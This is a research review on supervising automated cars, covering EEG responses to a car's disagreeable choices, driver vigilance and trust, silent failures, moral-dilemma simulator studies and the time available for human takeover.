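The P3 effect almost certainly occurred at the frontal and central sites on the head, although the paper contradicts itself about this. According to one sentence in the results, the difference between incongruent and congruent choices was significant only at the parietal electrodes, towards the back of the head. That sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", because the next lines, the discussion and the plot of the results all indicate the opposite. The plot marks the parietal difference as not significant. The researchers also report that eight of nine comparisons were significant, which fits if the parietal one was the exception.

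The location matters because it is the main reason Bertheau and colleagues give for thinking participants were surprised. A frontal effect suggests a P3a, whereas a parietal one would have suggested a P3b. The LPP effect was more widespread and did reach the parietal electrodes.

The pictures may account for part of the difference. Participants strongly preferred to spare the larger group, so when the AI's choice differed from theirs, it usually killed more characters and the picture showed more skulls. Emotional pictures increase the LPP even when nobody has made a decision, so participants might have reacted more strongly to many of these pictures even if they had expressed no preference. Using dilemmas with equal numbers on both sides, or adding a group of people who only watched, would help separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of disagreement.

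### Disagreeing about a left turn

A supervising driver is unlikely to see anything like an on-screen crash dilemma. In Bertheau and Herrmann's *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography* (2025), 33 people judged an everyday conflict instead. They watched simulator videos from the driver's seat of a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. When the video paused, they indicated whether they would take the next gap or wait. The car then did one or the other, never crashing, and they rated its behaviour on the same seven-point scale.

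The car again disagreed with the participant in half of 200 trials, and participants again preferred it to agree (d = 2.09). This time, the N2 was larger between 251 and 431 ms after the car disagreed (p < .001, η² = .32), while the P3 did not differ significantly (p = .39).

The paper is inconsistent about an earlier component, the N1. The results section reports no difference (p = .27), but the F statistic printed beside it would give a p value of about .004. The conclusion also lists the N1 among the effects. The abstract and the plotted waves agree with the report of no difference, so the F value and the conclusion are probably mistakes.

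Bertheau and Herrmann also compared the N2 with the ratings. Participants with a larger gap between their ratings of congruent and incongruent behaviour tended to have a larger N2 difference at the front of the head, with a correlation of .47. The correlations at the central and parietal sites were weak and not significant. With 33 people, the true frontal correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .15 to .70, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Because it compares people with one another, it doesn't show that a given person's N2 grows as the car's behaviour becomes less acceptable to them, which would have to be true for a car to use the signal.

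A simpler possible cause of the N2 difference is whether the car moved. Participants wanted to turn in about 70% of trials, so the car usually stayed still when it disagreed with them (incongruent trials) and usually drove off when it agreed (congruent trials). The researchers measured the ERP from the first video frame in which the car either moved or failed to move.

Bertheau and Herrmann find it encouraging that the brain responded when nothing on the screen had changed. But the N2 effect is a difference between two conditions, so it could come partly from the brain's response to movement in the congruent trials. Comparing only the trials in which the car turned would remove this problem, but each participant had an average of just 30 trials in which it turned against their wishes. The researchers leave the effect of visual movement for later work.

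The two experiments used the same participants, procedure and equipment, according to the methods section of the left-turn paper, so they are not independent evidence that the brain registers disagreement with a car. The team recruited 36 people, each of whom did both tasks on both days. Both analyses exclude two people who attended only one session, and the left-turn analysis also excludes one who chose to turn every time. Anything unusual about this group of young German drivers would affect both sets of results.

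If there were a general brain response to a car making the wrong choice, the same people should have shown it in both tasks. But the P3 effect appeared only with the crash dilemmas. The researchers didn't test the LPP in the left-turn task, but they found no P3 effect there between 439 and 689 ms, a window that covers nearly half of the period in which the LPP had differed in the crash dilemmas. They didn't test the N2 in the crash dilemmas. So far, no single component has distinguished agreement from disagreement in both tasks.

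### Surprise, disagreement or moral objection

In many P3 experiments the event of interest is rare, but here the AI disagreed as often as it agreed, so rarity cannot explain the larger P3 in the crash dilemmas. Participants may still have been surprised by disagreement, since people often assume that others share their view, and the AI had agreed with them in every practice trial. But after a few dozen trials they could have noticed that it disagreed about half the time, so an effect caused by surprise should have faded over the sessions. Bertheau and colleagues averaged the trials from both days, so their comparison cannot show whether it did.

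It is safer to describe the responses as reactions to disagreement, because the researchers manipulated whether the AI disagreed. A participant had just committed to one answer and saw the AI give the other. This would probably produce some response even if the question weren't moral, for example if the AI had picked a different holiday destination, but neither experiment included such a control.

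The evidence for moral objection is weaker still. Low ratings show that participants found the AI's choices unacceptable, but the same manipulation produced both the ratings and the brain responses, so one need not have caused the other. It is also unclear how seriously participants took the AI. At the end of the final session, 23.5% said they had known they weren't interacting with a real AI, and 44.1% weren't sure. Someone who suspects that a random number generator is choosing the victims may still dislike the outcome, but has little reason to feel moral outrage at the generator.

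A better test would have the AI disagree with people equally often about moral and trivial matters and compare their brain responses. It would also compare each person's responses to disagreements they found tolerable and ones they found outrageous. Until someone does this, a larger P3, LPP or N2 is best read as a sign that the car's choice mattered to the observer and differed from their own.

### What happens in the body

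The 41 volunteers in *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues, 2025) rode in the front passenger seat of a real car on a Hungarian test track, whereas participants in the experiments above never felt a car move. Each volunteer did two laps of about three minutes at up to 60 km/h, one with a professional driver at the wheel and one in self-driving mode, in varying order. Halfway round, the car swerved to avoid a dummy deer, and near the end it avoided a dummy child.

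Passengers blinked less in response to the dummies, and their head movements became more varied, with a mix of tiny and large fluctuations. Their eye movements changed in the same way near the deer but not near the child, perhaps because the child was visible well in advance on a straight stretch of road. These changes were broadly similar whoever or whatever was driving.

Neither of the two brain measures changed significantly near the deer or child dummies. One was an index of arousal, calculated from the balance of fast and slow brain rhythms. The other was an index of positive or negative feeling, calculated from the difference between the left and right sides of the forehead. The researchers recorded from only four scalp electrodes and had to discard nine people's EEG data, mostly because of movement or lost connections.

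This doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because the researchers averaged brain rhythms over stretches of around 20 seconds rather than measuring an ERP tied to an exact moment. A reaction lasting less than a second could easily disappear in such an average.

The index of feeling was lower throughout the self-driving lap, which Palatinus and colleagues interpret as a preference for the human driver. The group's earlier pilot with 38 volunteers, *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* (2022), also found a lower index during self-driving and no difference in arousal. The pilot also found less varied eye movements during automated driving, but the later study did not.

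These passengers probably weren't reacting to a decision. The self-driving mode replayed a human driver's recorded steering, braking and acceleration, so the car chose nothing. Swerving around a child is also what passengers would want, so the car's response wasn't unexpected, even if the event itself was, at least on the first lap. Passengers also have to move their head and eyes to compensate when a car swerves, whatever they think of the manoeuvre.

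Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overt Reactions*, tried to tell different reactions apart. Thirty people played a word game in a simulated driverless car while its voice assistant played music, ordered food and gave alerts. At set points, the assistant misbehaved in ways meant to cause surprise (an unexpected delivery fee), confusion (the wrong food) or frustration (repeated failure to place the order). Participants rated how unexpected, confusing and frustrating each interaction was right after it ended, and the researchers analysed video of their faces.

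Ratings of frustration differed between all three kinds of fault, but ratings of unexpectedness and confusion didn't distinguish the faults designed to confuse from those designed to frustrate. Participants found the faults designed to surprise them the least unexpected, so the label "surprise" is questionable. Their facial movements also differed on average between the kinds of fault, mainly in blinking, tightening of the eyelids and movements around the mouth. But Ngo and colleagues tested many facial measurements and report the ones that differed most, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also note that some people hardly reacted at all. Their participants were annoyed about a delivery fee, and nobody has shown that the same facial movements would distinguish a driver who is confused by an overtaking manoeuvre from one who thinks it is wrong.

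### Whether a car could use the signal

Bertheau and her co-authors hope that a car could eventually detect these responses and explain its choice or drive differently, without the person pressing anything. This would be especially useful for people who can't easily operate a control. It would also help fallback users and passengers, who may have no other quick way to tell the car they object.

The main obstacle is that an ERP is an average, while a car would have to recognise the response to a single event. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tried to recognise single responses to hazards. They had participants sit in a simulator and watch hours of video in which pedestrians stepped out, cars cut in or traffic ahead braked hard. They then tested whether a neural network could detect from short stretches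 of EEG that a danger had just appeared.

The team measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangers the network detected and the share of harmless moments it correctly classified as harmless. Guessing would score 50%. The network scored 85.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on the same person, 77.0% when the test data came from a different day, and 64.9% on people whose data wasn't used in training. The 11 participants (the researchers discarded the data of four others) wore laboratory equipment with conductive paste and weren't in a moving vehicle, where vibration and head movements would make the signal noisier.

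Detecting an objection to a car's choice is probably harder than detecting danger. A pedestrian stepping into the road is a sudden event with a clear starting point. Yang and colleagues found weaker and later P3 responses when a car ahead braked, apparently because the danger had no obvious starting point. Many everyday conflicts also lack one. When a car gradually drifts too close to a cyclist, the person watching has plenty to object to, but there is no clear moment from which to measure an ERP.

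Objectionable decisions are also rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a supervising driver would object to 1 in every 1,000 of the car's decisions, and a detector catches 80% of these but raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, which matches the network's overall score for danger when Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same person.

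Over 100,000 decisions, the driver would object to 100, and the detector would catch 80 of them. It would also raise 9,990 false alarms among the 99,900 decisions the driver was happy with. Only 80 of the 10,070 alarms, or about 0.8%, would be real. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumptions when the detection rate stays at 80%.

| Share of decisions the person objects to | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
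|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the laboratory) | 10% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 44% |

The same detector would seem excellent in an experiment where the car disagrees with the user half the time, but on the road about 99 out of 100 of its alarms would be false. Even cutting false alarms a hundredfold would leave more than half of the alarms false. The results would be worse for a new user, for whom accuracy is around 65%. If the detector caught 65% of objectionable decisions and had a 35% false alarm rate, only about 1 alarm in 540 would be real.

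How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does in response. Displaying an unneeded short explanation is fairly harmless, though a false alarm at every tenth decision would soon become annoying. Abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre halfway through could cause a crash. Combining EEG with other evidence, such as eye movements or the distance to the cyclist, might reduce false alarms, but if the car's sensors can already detect that it is passing too closely, it has little need for EEG.

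A live EEG signal would also arrive too late in a crash dilemma. Yang and colleagues' network calculates an answer in about 11 ms, but it uses EEG recorded up to a second after the danger begins. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres in that second, so in the left-turn scene it would already be partway across the junction. A live signal is more plausible for slow situations or for deciding what to explain afterwards.

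Even a perfect detector would show only that a person objected, not whether they were right. In the left-turn experiment, the car never had an accident, so every turn that participants objected to ended safely. Participants also became more willing over time to turn through small gaps, which the researchers take as a sign of growing trust. A car that adapted to each person's early objections would have learned preferences that didn't last. In a crash dilemma, it might learn to protect its owner by endangering other people. The car would also be collecting brain data, which Yang and colleagues point out may reveal a good deal about a person's mental and emotional state.

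In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use brain signals to train the driving software, so the car doesn't have to read anyone's brain on the road. They recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a virtual reality driving simulator as the car ahead braked without warning. They used the recordings to train a network to predict from the view of the road whether the scene would produce a strong event-related potential (ERP). Its predictions were 82% accurate. They then trained driving software by trial and error in simulation, penalizing it for getting into situations where the network predicted a strong response.

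In the emergency braking test, software trained with the brain-based penalty averaged a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for software trained without it and 66 for software trained on people's preferences between pairs of video clips. Results varied widely between training runs, so the advantage over the preference-trained software is uncertain. The method avoids false alarms in traffic and needs no electrodes in the car. But the software learns to avoid scenes in which drivers have to react sharply, which doesn't show whether they would approve of its choices.

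In some of Zhuang and colleagues' sessions, software handled the accelerator and brakes, and participants only steered. Their P3 responses to sudden braking ahead were much smaller in these sessions than when they had to brake themselves. Preparing to press a pedal may account for some of the difference. But if handing over the driving also weakens the brain's response to danger, the signal will be weakest in people who supervise the car without driving it, and they are the people who most need to be monitored.

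## Watching the car and taking over in time

To stop an automated car from doing something objectionable, a supervising driver has to be watching, notice the problem, realize that the car won't deal with it, decide what to do instead, and brake or steer in time. If any of these steps fails, the car does what it would have done without a driver.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, so any account of the whole sequence joins up results from different people in different situations.

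### Why attention drifts

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when they tested radar operators, and they call the decline in performance a vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. The decrement is more likely when the task demands little and the thing to watch for is rare, and supervising a good Level 2 system meets both conditions. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, argue that drivers relieved of some of the driving can become less vigilant and pay less attention to the road.

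Complacency is a separate problem from loss of vigilance. A rest or a cup of coffee may restore vigilance, but it won't change a driver's belief that the car can cope. A driver who has watched the car handle a thousand junctions has good reason to expect that it will handle the next one. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 km. Someone who drives 50 km a day will wait more than a year for the first one, on average, and by then will be used to not intervening. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, call this an irony of automation: the better the system, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to resume control.

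Field studies suggest that drivers' habits can change within a few weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied people driving Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using the system as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

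*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of the same system with 29 people in three groups. Two of the groups became more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free in the last two weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the third group did both often from the start and was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

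IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention-related warnings, according to Fast Company Middle East, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

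A driver can nudge the steering wheel to show that they have a hand on it without watching the road or paying attention. One user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system beeped and shut itself off. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get around.

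Research on eye movements has found similar results. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that in hands-off Level 2 driving, drivers' gaze wanders more, and they pay less attention to the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger might appear. In the simulator experiment reported in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants looked at a tablet more often and checked the speedometer less during automated driving than during manual driving. The extra glances at the tablet are more worrying than the fewer speed checks, which are reasonable when the car controls the speed.

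Researchers from MIT and IIHS found that drivers wait for "windows of opportunity" to look away from the road and do other things, according to MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*. This would be sensible if drivers could predict when the car would make a mistake. US investigators have examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics reports that the driver in Texas was looking for navigation information on the car's screen, and that the driver in Pennsylvania was impaired and using a phone.

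According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), most of this research used early Level 2 systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to them. Newer cars monitor their drivers more closely, which should improve attention, but they also drive better, which probably reduces it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

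### Errors that come without a warning

Looking away is riskier because the car can fail silently, meaning the automation makes an error without warning the person supervising. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, explain that the software may fail to detect a hazard or may plan a path that runs into it. In either case, the car keeps driving and doesn't request a takeover. They give the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as a real example. In the Delft simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car fails to detect a motorcyclist.

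Research on takeovers has focused on cases where the driver gets a warning. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for instance, participants in a simulated Level 3 car worked on a memory task until they received a takeover request seven seconds before a collision. Wang, He and colleagues suspect that failures that come without a takeover request are more common in Level 2 cars.

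Drivers respond to such failures late. Wang, He and colleagues review earlier experiments in which drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed further out of their lane when lane-keeping silently failed. Drivers also braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that simulator drivers began responding to hazards later under Level 2 automation, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them had responded proactively. A supervising driver can't easily be as cautious, because they would constantly be overriding a car that was about to slow down anyway.

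Wang, He and colleagues put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped into the road from behind an advertising board. Some participants saw a coloured box around everything the car had detected, so a missing box meant that the car had missed something. These boxes improved participants' awareness of the situation more than a display of the car's planned path did. However, people who experience six failures in one session learn to look for missing boxes. An owner who has seen thousands of correct boxes may not notice when one is absent.

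A car gives no warning before it makes a decision that the driver finds unethical, and such a decision may be harder to spot than a failure to detect something. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver can see someone in the road and feel that the car isn't slowing down. When it is about to pass a cyclist with 90 cm to spare instead of 150 cm, there is much less for the driver to notice.

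### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

Some drivers watch the road, notice an obstacle and still do nothing. The best evidence comes from a test track near Gothenburg, where a team from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo had 76 people supervise a car for half an hour. Victor and colleagues first reported that some of them crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes what each driver did and when.

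The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and seemed to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat could control it. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. They had also explained that the system had limitations, giving objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene. Sixty of the participants had learned this in classroom training. A researcher in the back triggered a reminder whenever a participant looked away too often or for too long.

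After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 m away. Participants had three seconds to react, though they could have glimpsed the object from the top of a rise about eight seconds earlier. Their own car neither braked nor warned them, and 21 of the 76 participants (28%) hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
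|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so inattention at the last moment can't explain the crashes. Drivers were also just as likely to hit the car as the garbage bag, so the crashes can't be explained by people deciding that the bag was safe to hit. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, a third didn't have a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

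Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference. Among the 60 people in the larger experiment, those with the rule began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. Holding the wheel might still help with other failures, such as a car that swerves abruptly or drifts out of its lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored attention reminders coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning if the system had made them hold the wheel after the reminders.

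Trust made a much larger difference. Right after the event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Everyone who crashed gave a high rating. Drivers with high trust noticed something unusual as early as those with low trust, on average about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but they started steering later. The median was 1.1 seconds before the object for drivers with high trust and 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

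Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at the threat is not enough if the driver doesn't understand that they need to act.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have affected their ratings. Those who hit the balloon car may have said they trusted the automation to explain why they did nothing, and those who steered around it may have concluded that they had never really trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe the link with trust as an association, not a cause. The drivers' behaviour before the event is better evidence, because the outcome couldn't have influenced it. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour.

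Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 25 still avoided the object. A single event can't show whether drivers trust a car as much as it deserves, which is known as trust calibration.

Pipkorn and colleagues treat this event as a limitation that they had described in advance, and they reserve the term "silent failure" for malfunctions. The two differ little for the driver, because in either case the car fails to respond and no alarm sounds.

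The drivers on the track faced no moral question. Presumably they all agreed that the car should avoid the obstacle, yet they waited too long for it to do so. They would probably wait at least as long if the right action were debatable, because being unsure what the car should do would give them another reason to hesitate.

### Two seconds to choose

A driver who realises they must act still has to decide how. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, tested this in a simulator with 32 people driving manually at 45 mph. Fog hid a pedestrian crossing until the car was two seconds away. In the 16 seconds before that, the screen repeatedly went black for two seconds at a time to imitate a driver glancing at something inside the car.

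Sixteen participants came upon five pedestrians ahead and one to the left. Braking couldn't prevent a crash, so the utilitarian choice was to swerve left and hit one person instead of five. Only 43% did so, which must be seven people. With so few participants, the true figure could be from 20% to 69%.

Samuel and colleagues compare this with the 89% who made the utilitarian choice in an earlier virtual reality experiment by Navarrete and colleagues. The difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is weak. Navarrete's participants operated a switch to divert a tram rather than steering a car at 45 mph. Samuel and colleagues say these participants had four seconds to decide, but their own introduction attributes that time limit to a different experiment. The statistical test also treats the 89% as exact, although it is an estimate from a sample.

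The other 16 participants are a better comparison because they could save everyone by swerving. They faced the same five pedestrians, but with nobody to the left. Only 10 of them (62.5%) managed to swerve. Hardly anyone would choose to hit five people when they could hit nobody, so the other six almost certainly couldn't respond in time.

If the same share of drivers were unable to respond in the first scene, about ten of those 16 people could have swerved, and seven did. The utilitarian share would then be 70% among those who had a choice. This is a rough estimate from a few people, but it suggests that inability to respond accounts for much of the gap between 43% and 89%. The difference between the two scenes is only three people, which could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the single pedestrian's presence affected what drivers did.

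The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers had asked everyone to stay in the right-hand lane, but they had to leave it to save the five.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that stress narrowed drivers' attention, so that they stared at the group instead of looking for a way out. Their eye-tracking results offer little support for this. The only significant drop was in glances towards the right edge of the crossing in the first scene, and it began before any pedestrians were visible.

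For *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross had 16 people manually drive a simulated car at about 30 mph until an oncoming truck pulled out from behind a school bus. The brakes stopped working, so they could only steer into the bus, steer into barriers or let the truck hit them. Afterwards they watched a video of the scene and named the most ethical response. Eleven (68.75%) named an action that spared the bus, but only seven (43.75%) had spared it while driving. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small group.

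All of the drivers described the event as sudden, quick or unexpected, and none described it as an ethical choice. Pradhan and colleagues aren't even sure that the drivers noticed the bus. If the drivers didn't notice it, they didn't choose to endanger the people on it, and we can't infer their values from what they did in the simulator.

More time may help drivers who fail because they have too little. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 students drive towards a bus and a truck that came into view four, five or seven seconds ahead. At two seconds, whichever vehicle was behind pulled out into the student's lane. The students, who couldn't brake, made the choice the researchers counted as utilitarian, which broadly meant sparing the bus, in 44% of scenes with four seconds' preview, 74% with five and 61% with seven.

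These percentages probably reflect steering habits more than time. When the truck pulled out, anyone who swerved right or carried straight on spared the bus, and 80% of the responses counted as utilitarian. When the bus pulled out, sparing it generally meant steering left into the truck, and only 40% of the responses counted as utilitarian. People who simply dislike steering into the oncoming lane would produce the same pattern.

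The order of the scenes was also the same for everyone. In the scenes with the truck pulling out, the share of utilitarian choices rose over the session from 65% to 84% to 90%. With the bus pulling out, it fell from 65% to 32% to 23%. Students settling into a habit would produce this pattern, and habit fits the results better than preview time does. Preview also only let the students see the vehicles earlier, and they always had two seconds once the danger appeared.

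### Reacting first and choosing later

The experiments above used manual driving. In *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Moran, 2024), 36 people took over from an automated car in a simulator, 12 times each. Two pedestrians started crossing the road, with labels such as "terrorist", "judge" or "orphan" above their heads, and the driver had just under three seconds to take over. Participants knew that emergencies were coming, and Moran halved the power of the brakes so that they would have to steer.

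In questionnaires, people take longer to choose between two lives they value about equally, but in the simulator the difference in value had no detectable effect on reaction time. Participants braked or moved the wheel as soon as the labels appeared, and picked a direction afterwards. In one trial, the driver steered to the middle of the road before choosing whom to hit.

In the end, participants tended to hit the person whom respondents in an earlier survey had valued less, especially when the difference was large. They also strongly tended to stay in their lane, whoever was in it. Moran treated hundreds of trials from only 36 people as independent, so the effect of value is less certain than the statistics suggest. Some participants said the experiment felt like a video game, and some of the older ones had trouble reading the labels.

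The gap between reacting and choosing matters for how takeovers are designed. Moran's simulator, like many Level 2 systems, gave drivers full control as soon as they pressed the brake or turned the wheel with some force, often before they had decided where to go. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described taking over without meaning to, for example when the car jerked the steering wheel while they were holding it. In a crash dilemma, a startled driver might cancel the car's manoeuvre halfway through without having a better one in mind.

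Samuel and colleagues argue that software could make the choice that drivers would have made with more time. This depends on people agreeing about what that choice is, and they often don't. But the idea does undermine one argument for human control, which is that it lets people act on their considered values. A person who takes over with two seconds left has little time to think, so they are unlikely to be acting on those values.

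### Whether people would want to take over

A driver with enough time may still prefer to leave the decision to the car. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, Ju and Kim (2024) asked 500 Korean university students to imagine riding in a Level 3 car at 100 km/h. Half watched simulated drives and half read a description. One road led to a cliff, and a group of pedestrians blocked the other. The car announced which road it would take, and the students could let the car proceed or take over and choose either road.

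When the car was heading for the cliff, 88.2% of the students said they would take over, compared with 59.4% when it was heading for the pedestrians. Ju and Kim attribute the difference mainly to self-preservation. In their account, people step in when their own life is at risk, but otherwise many are happy to leave the responsibility to the car.

These figures combine takeovers in which the student chose a different road from the car with those in which the student kept to the car's choice. The paper reports how often students who agreed with the car's choice took over, so readers can separate the two.

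| The car's plan | Leave it to the car | Take over, same road | Take over, other road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the cliff | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Hit the pedestrians | 41% | 21% | 38% |

40% of the students would have taken over to drive themselves off the cliff. Self-preservation can't explain this. They may have wanted to make the decision themselves, or hoped for a chance to save everyone once they had control.

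The car's plan also seems to have influenced whom students were willing to sacrifice. When the car was heading for the cliff, 52% chose the cliff, with or without taking over. When it was heading for the pedestrians, only 38% did. The same students answered both questions, so on balance about one in seven went along with the car's plan each time. The questions always came in the same order, though, which may have affected the answers.

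Nobody in this survey had to take over a car, and there was no time limit, so the percentages measure how people like to think of themselves. They still show that wanting to hold the wheel is separate from wanting a different outcome. Ju and Kim suggest that a car could encourage takeovers by not announcing its plan when the driver is safe, so that the driver doesn't leave the decision to the car. This might produce more takeovers, but it would withhold the information the driver would need to object on the pedestrians' behalf.

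### The time budget

A driver who is willing to take over may still not have time to stop. A car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) covers about 40 m in two seconds. Samuel and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a typical time for a driver to perceive a hazard and respond, during which the car covers 30 m. Hard braking on a dry road can realistically slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 29 m. The driver therefore needs 59 m to stop but has only 40 m, so the car will still be doing about 36 mph when it reaches the pedestrians.

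The warning needed to stop in time is the reaction time plus the speed divided by twice the deceleration.

| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Reaction distance (1.5 s) | Braking distance | Warning needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 27 m | 20 m | 13 m | 2.5 s |
| 45 mph | 40 m | 30 m | 29 m | 2.9 s |
| 70 mph | 63 m | 47 m | 70 m | 3.7 s |

Every extra second of reaction time adds a second to the last column. US road designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to react, a standard that Moran cites. Using that figure would raise the requirement at 45 mph to 3.9 seconds.

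Swerving can be quicker. If the tyres can also accelerate the car sideways at 7 metres per second squared, moving across a 3.5 m lane takes at least one second. Adding the reaction time gives 2.5 seconds, still more than Samuel's participants had. Those who avoided the group must have reacted faster than average or needed less than a full lane.

A supervising driver also has less time to respond, because they often react to the car's failure to deal with a hazard rather than to the hazard itself. Suppose the software can brake as hard as a person and needs no time to react. At 45 mph, it could wait to brake until the car was 29 m, or 1.4 seconds, from a pedestrian and still stop in time. A driver who waited until then to see whether it would brake would have less than a typical reaction time left, so the car would hit the pedestrian at full speed.

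Cars normally brake earlier and more gently than this, so a driver who knows how the car usually brakes would get a cue sooner. But the high-trust drivers on the test track seem to have waited for the car to act.

A fallback user in a Level 3 car gets more time if the car requests a takeover. Ju and Kim note that Mercedes-Benz allows ten seconds, in line with UN regulations, and a car at 45 mph covers 200 m in that time. Ten seconds is enough to look up, take the wheel and steer around roadworks. But the car has to detect the problem ten seconds in advance, which it can't do when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

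### Which decisions a person can still change

A person in the car has practically no chance of overriding it in a crash dilemma. If the car swerves to avoid one group of pedestrians and heads for someone else, it can cross a lane in about a second, which is less time than a typical driver takes to react. Drivers who happen to see the danger first can act before the car does, but they can't wait to see what it does and then correct it.

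Everyday conflicts give drivers more time. In the cyclist scene from the first section, a car doing 45 mph approaches a cyclist riding half as fast, so the gap closes at about 10 metres per second. A driver who spots the cyclist 100 m ahead has ten seconds to decide whether the car should overtake. They can brake and stay behind at any time until the car draws level with the cyclist. After that, steering back into the lane would endanger the cyclist.

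How close the car passes to a cyclist is harder to correct, because the gap becomes clear only when the car is nearly alongside. A driver who thinks the gap was too small can do little about it then, but can take over before the next cyclist. A left turn across traffic is also hard to correct once the car has started it. The driver can keep the car waiting as long as they like, but stopping it halfway across the junction would leave it in the path of oncoming vehicles.

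Speed is the easiest decision to override, and often the most important. Samuel's participants drove at 45 mph in fog and could see only 40 m ahead. At 34 mph, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could have stopped before the crossing and avoided the dilemma. Someone supervising an automated car through the same fog would have had only two seconds to choose between the pedestrians, but several minutes to notice that the car was going too fast and slow it down.

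## How a car's choices and explanations change trust

Trust affects when a supervising driver steps in, and it changes with what the car does and tells the driver. All 21 drivers who hit the obstacle on the Gothenburg test track said afterwards that they had trusted the car highly. Too little trust can also be dangerous, for example if a nervous driver brakes halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre that was going well.

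### Trust, reliance and calibration

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) defines trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as leaving the automation on or looking away from the road. Trust calibration is how well this reliance matches the car's reliability, so someone who barely relies on an unreliable car is well calibrated.

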